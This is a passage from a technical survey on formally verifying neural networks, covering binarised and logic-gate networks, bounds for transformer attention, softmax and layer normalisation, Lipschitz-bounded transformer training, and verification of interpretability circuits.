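One response is to verify the program that implements the network, using tools that model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answer for each program, in many cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. The tools could not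 reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for functions the tools did not fully support, such as tanh, barely improved the results.

In a binarised network, the sums inside the hidden layers are small integers, which a computer calculates exactly regardless of the order of addition. A proof about the network therefore also applies to the running program, if the program uses the same integer thresholds as the solver's constraints.

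The solver may still contain errors. SAT solvers can usually record their reasoning in a standard format so that an independent program can check it. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this format doesn't support the counting constraints in MiniSatCS. Specialisation made the solver faster, but it also means that its "robust" verdicts can't be checked this way without further work.

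### Truth tables and logic gates

Some designs avoid large counting constraints inside the network by building it from small logical functions. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) replaces convolutional filters with learned blocks and writes each block's behaviour as a truth table, which lists its outputs for all possible inputs. A table for n binary inputs has 2ⁿ rows, so this is practical only if each block has few inputs. The tables are then converted into logical rules that give the same answers as the network. A further step reduces the number of rules, which may reduce accuracy.

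Logic-gate networks replace each neuron with a gate that has two binary inputs, such as AND or XOR. The connections are random and stay fixed. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input functions, and afterwards it becomes one of them. Encoding an AND gate takes three clauses and an XOR gate four, so the SAT formula grows linearly with the number of gates. Counting is necessary only at the end, when the network predicts the class with the most true outputs.

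Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, use this to prove properties of all possible inputs, not just those near a test example. One property is fairness. If two people differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender, the network must put them in the same class whenever its confidence in the first person's class exceeds a threshold. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the outputs that are true. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and the solver searches for a pair that breaks the rule.

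They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets of personal records, such as credit and census data, with 7 to 16 features. They describe the networks' accuracy as competitive. For one of their largest networks, with 900 gates, every fairness query at a fixed threshold took less than 10 seconds.

Kresse and colleagues then searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which each network is fair with respect to gender or ethnicity, with a limit of eight hours. The search succeeded for every network except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. That dataset has the most features of the five, and networks with just a few hundred gates were too hard for the solver. Earlier researchers had trained logic-gate networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Kresse and colleagues tested these global proofs only on the five tabular datasets.

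## Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that are hard to bound even loosely, whereas a solver can describe logic gates exactly. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as "at a very early stage". LipNeXt avoids the difficulty by leaving out attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers from other networks.

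A transformer represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) or each patch of an image as a vector. Attention lets every position collect information from the others. If position i has the vector xᵢ, one attention head computes

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ
sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)
oᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the number of entries in a query q or key k. The third line, called softmax, turns the scores s into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output oᵢ is a weighted average of the values v. An ordinary two-layer network then processes each position separately. Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply around these steps, keeps the vectors at a steady scale.

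### Products, softmax and division

In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies varying quantities by fixed weights, so linear bounds stay linear. In attention, both factors vary with the input, first when queries meet keys and again when the weights p meet the values. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believed to be the first verifier for these networks. For a product of x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], they use the bounds

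l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is (u_y − l_y)(x − l_x), which can be as large as the product of the two interval widths. If x lies in [1, 2] and y in [3, 5], the bounds at x = 2 and y = 3 are 6 and 8, while the true product is 6. Each score in their networks is a sum of 64 such products, so the errors add up.

Softmax adds a division in which the numerator is also part of the denominator. For two scores s₁ and s₂, each between −1 and 1, the first weight is 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), which lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic puts both exponentials in [0.37, 2.72] and their sum in [0.74, 5.44], then divides the largest numerator by the smallest denominator. This gives an upper bound of 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1.

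Linear bounds keep more of the dependence, but the lower bound on eˣ must stay positive. If the lower bound on the denominator reached zero, the quotient would have no upper bound. On [−2, 2], the natural lower bound for eˣ is the tangent at the midpoint, 1 + x, which is negative at the left end. Shi and colleagues therefore move the tangent point to −1.01, which keeps the line positive but lowers it to 1.5 at the right end, where eˣ is 7.4. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for softmax. These bounds raised the share of 500 test images that the verifier could prove robust on three small attention networks for MNIST.

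Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ:

f(x) = w(x − μ)/σ + b, with σ = √(average of (xᵢ − μ)² + a small constant).

If an entry may lie on either side of the mean, the best linear lower bound on its squared deviation that never goes negative is 0. When this is true of many entries, the verifier has to allow for a standard deviation σ close to zero. With a constant of 0.00001 added to the variance, the verifier's lower bound on σ could be as low as 0.003, and dividing by that would multiply every error by more than 300.

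Attention also makes each position depend on all the others. A full backward pass, as in CROWN, needs a matrix for every pair of positions, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Shi and colleagues carry the bounds forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. On a small network, this cut the time from 140 to 26 seconds and left the bounds almost unchanged.

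### Layer normalisation without the variance

The simplest design change is to drop σ and compute w(x − μ) + b. This function is linear, so it adds no relaxation error of its own. Shi and colleagues tested the change on networks that classify restaurant reviews (Yelp) and film reviews (SST) as positive or negative. They let the vector of one word move by a Euclidean distance r and searched for the largest r at which the verifier could still prove that the prediction would not change. For comparison, they tried replacing the word with every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the closest one that changed the prediction.

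| Network | Layer normalisation | Accuracy | Proved radius | Closest word that changes the prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| | Without variance | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| | Without variance | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
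| | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |
| SST, 1 layer | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.08% |
| | Without variance | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.7 | 69% |
| | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.6 | 71% |

The ratio is the fairest comparison because word vectors are on a different scale in the standard networks. On the one-layer Yelp network, the ratio rose from 0.13% to 48%, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The radii are averages over only ten sentences, but the effect is far too large to be due to the choice of sentences.

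Removing layer normalisation altogether worked just as well, so networks this shallow hardly need it. Larger networks may need it, since training diverged when another group removed it from a 145-million-parameter language model without limiting the model's weights.

The bounds still loosen with depth after the design change. Without the variance term, the ratio on Yelp fell from 48% for one layer to 14% for two and 7% for three. Interval arithmetic did far worse, with a proved radius of 0.0003 for one layer and less than a billionth for three. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because no technique at the time could bound them tightly.

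### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Brau and colleagues note that attention, unlike other standard layers, has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. This rules out using a global Lipschitz bound to avoid relaxations.

A small example shows why. Let every vector be a single number, let all the weight matrices equal 1, and take three positions with the values 0, a and −a. All scores at the first position are 0, so its output is the plain average, 0. Now change the first value from 0 to a small number t. Its scores with the other two positions become ta and −ta, which shifts weight from −a to a, and the output becomes

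(t·exp(t²) + a·exp(ta) − a·exp(−ta)) / (exp(t²) + exp(ta) + exp(−ta)).

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is (1 + 2a²)/3. For a = 10 it is 67, and for a = 100 it is 6,667. Because a is unbounded, so is the slope. Large keys make the weights sensitive to the query, and values that lie far apart turn a small shift in weight into a large change in the output.

Limiting the size of every input also limits attention's slope, so a designer can make attention Lipschitz this way.

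### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, do this for language models. They measure vectors by their root mean square (RMS), which is the Euclidean length divided by √d, and take the largest RMS over all positions. Their transformer differs from the usual one in four ways:

- Attention divides the scores by d instead of √d, and its output by 3. If queries and keys have an RMS of at most 1, the scores then stay between −1 and 1.
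- Each block's output is averaged with its input, as (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x) for N layers, where a standard transformer adds the two. Plain addition can double the Lipschitz constant at every step.
- The activation is GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope.
- There is no layer normalisation.

If the scores are limited to between −1 and 1, no attention weight can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token then gets at most 0.7% of the attention, so the network can't focus on one particular word. Scaling the scores up again lets it do so but loosens the bound.

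The weight matrices also need a limit, σ_max, on their spectral norm, which is the most they can stretch a vector. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes this easier because, unlike the usual AdamW, it guarantees that each update has a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate η. Weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, then keeps the norm at or below 1/λ, where shrinkage and growth cancel.

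A more selective method, spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the directions that a matrix stretches most. It replaces W with P = W − αWWᵀW, and then replaces P with P + αPPᵀP. Together these steps turn each stretching factor s into p + αp³, where p = s − αs³. With α = 0.1, a factor of 1 becomes 0.973, while a factor of 0.1 changes by less than a millionth. The method needs only matrix multiplications. Newhouse and colleagues choose α just large enough to cancel the largest increase that one Muon update can cause.

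The next table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens in unseen internet text that the model predicts correctly. LipsFormer is an earlier design that doesn't limit the weights during training.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
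| σ_max = 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| σ_max = 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| σ_max = 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| σ_max = 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A transformer trained with a Lipschitz bound of 10 loses almost half the accuracy of the standard model. To match the standard model, it needs a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

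The bound grows so large because it multiplies the worst cases of successive layers. With σ_max = 16, the two matrices of a feed-forward block can together stretch distances by a factor of 256. In a network with 24 such averaging steps, each feed-forward block multiplies the bound by up to 1 + 255/24 ≈ 11.6, and twelve of them multiply it by about 10¹³. Attention increases the bound far more, since its constant grows with the size of its inputs, which every earlier layer may have enlarged. The measured activations suggest that the network never comes near this worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the standard model's.

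### What these bounds can prove

At competitive accuracy, the certified radii are too small to be useful. Even if the highest score exceeded the second highest by 1,000, the certified radius would be below 10⁻²⁶⁰. Different numbers in 32-bit arithmetic are at least 10⁻⁴⁵ apart, so the certificate would cover only the original input.

Even the bound of 10 barely limits the effect of changing a word. In that model, the vectors that enter the last layer have an RMS of at most 1, and the final scale is 8, so two sets of output scores can differ by at most about 16. Replacing a token with an unrelated one moves its vector by roughly √2, for which the Lipschitz bound permits a change of 14, only slightly less than the 16 that holds without it. The bound is also weak for small changes, because it limits only the RMS change over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the whole change fell on one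 token's score, that score could move by 224 times the RMS change.

Small transformers do better, and one with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's texts. Its loss was lower than a larger standard model's, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the standard model may not have been tuned carefully. They tested adversarial attacks on an image classifier without attention. With a bound of 15.2, it resisted the attacks better than a network with the same 45% accuracy and a bound of 7,619.

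### Using the mechanism in the proof

Relaxations and Lipschitz bounds do not take into account what a network has learned. Knowing how a network arrives at its answers can sometimes make a property much less work to prove.

One example is a transformer with one attention layer that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Each token has a fixed value between −10 and 10, and the output is the attention-weighted average of the four values. The token "alarm" has the value 10, and the property to prove is that the output exceeds 8 whenever "alarm" appears. Testing every input that contains "alarm" would take about 3.9 million runs.

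Suppose inspection shows that attention singles out "alarm". If word order plays no role, this claim depends only on pairs of tokens, so a table of 100 × 100 scores can confirm it. If "alarm" always scores at least 4 higher than any other token, its weight is at least e⁴/(e⁴ + 3) ≈ 0.948, and the output is at least 0.948 × 10 − 0.052 × 10 ≈ 8.96. The proof takes 10,000 checks instead of millions of runs, but it loses some precision because it assumes that the three other tokens have the worst possible value. In a deep network, these losses would accumulate across layers unless the proof also accounted for what those tokens do.

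This approach depends on the explanation being right. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms that networks have learned, often describe a behaviour by a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces it. They usually test a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that the circuit and the network agree on whole regions of inputs:

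‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where f_G is the full network, and f_C is the circuit with every other component fixed at a constant. To put this into a form that verifiers accept, they place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed the same input to both and bound the difference between their outputs.

A circuit may match the network only for the particular constants a researcher chose for the other components. Patching robustness is a stronger property that requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's for all values those components could take across a region of inputs.

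A useful circuit should also be small, but smallness is hard to define. In an example from the paper, six components compute functions of two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the network combines them by exclusive or (XOR) to get x₂. One possible circuit contains the components x₂, x₁ and x₁. Removing any one of them changes the result, but removing both copies of x₁ does not, so a circuit with one component is enough. Ensuring that no single component can be removed can take on the order of n² verifier calls for n components. A binary search takes about log n calls but gives a weaker guarantee.

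Hadad and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers from the verification literature, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. They report that even tiny perturbations broke the agreement for circuits found by sampling. The proofs establish that a circuit is faithful to its network, not that the network is correct. The proofs are also limited to sizes that α,β-CROWN can handle, and each query includes both the circuit and the whole network.

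### How large a transformer can be

The size of transformer that can be verified depends on the property. For robustness, α,β-CROWN proved most of the 2026 competition's queries on vision transformers with up to 76,000 parameters. The sentiment classifiers of Shi and colleagues were larger, with roughly 1.6 million weights in three layers plus the word vectors, but the proved radii were small. Newhouse and colleagues proved a Lipschitz bound of 10 for a model with 145 million parameters. By comparison, Kimi K2, a language model from 2025, has a trillion parameters.

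Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to reduce memory use by splitting verification across two graphics processors. They tested two methods. One is the method that loosened the bounds of deep digit classifiers. The other stores half of each weight matrix on each processor and reassembles a matrix just before the verifier needs it. This second method doesn't change the arithmetic, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. It cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide, fully connected networks.

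With branch and bound, the saving disappeared because slopes, rather than weights, fill the memory. α,β-CROWN tunes a separate slope for each neuron's lower line, in every sub-problem and for every output it bounds. For a six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, these slopes took up about 1.5 GB. A vision transformer with 75,000 parameters, or 0.3 MB of weights, needed about 1 GB on each processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin showed that the two-processor version handles this transformer correctly, but they didn't report proving any property of it.

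Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved a property of a residual network for CIFAR-100, but a single processor could prove it too. They put the network's weights at 95 MB, or about 24 million numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.8 million parameters that the 2026 competition lists for its largest CIFAR-100 network. Their largest layer had about a billion weights, but they used it only to measure memory. Spreading the work over processors has therefore not yet produced a proof for a larger transformer. They consider dividing the slopes between processors the most important next step.

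### Which property to prove

Even with more memory, it would be unclear what to prove about a language model. Robustness is a reasonable requirement for images because changing a picture's colours by two steps doesn't change what it shows. Text has no equivalent, because most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word, and a nearby word may have a different meaning.

Since text is discrete, verifying simple properties may not require a relaxation. A 32-word sentence and a 50,000-word vocabulary allow 1.6 million single-word replacements, which a computer can try one by one. Shi and colleagues did much the same to find the closest word that changes a prediction. With two replacements, there are more than a trillion possibilities, so bounds become necessary. Some replacements should change the answer, so someone has to decide which ones the property covers.

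The output is even harder to specify. A classifier's robustness can be written as an inequality between scores, but "the answer is true" or "the answer is harmless" can't, because the same content can be worded in many ways. A language model also generates one token at a time and takes each token back as input, so a proof about a whole answer has to cover many successive runs of the network.

Implementation details also affect what a proof means. An attention mask determines which positions a token can read from. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that a certificate computed with the wrong mask is still valid, but for a different computation. Their framework defines networks in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, and makes the mask part of the definition of attention. It then checks bounds from external verifiers against that definition.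 The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

Some properties can be specified without defining a good answer. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, and the circuit guarantees of Hadad and colleagues compare a network with a part of itself. Both make sense for a language model of any size, so the main obstacle to verifying them is getting bounds tight enough to be informative.
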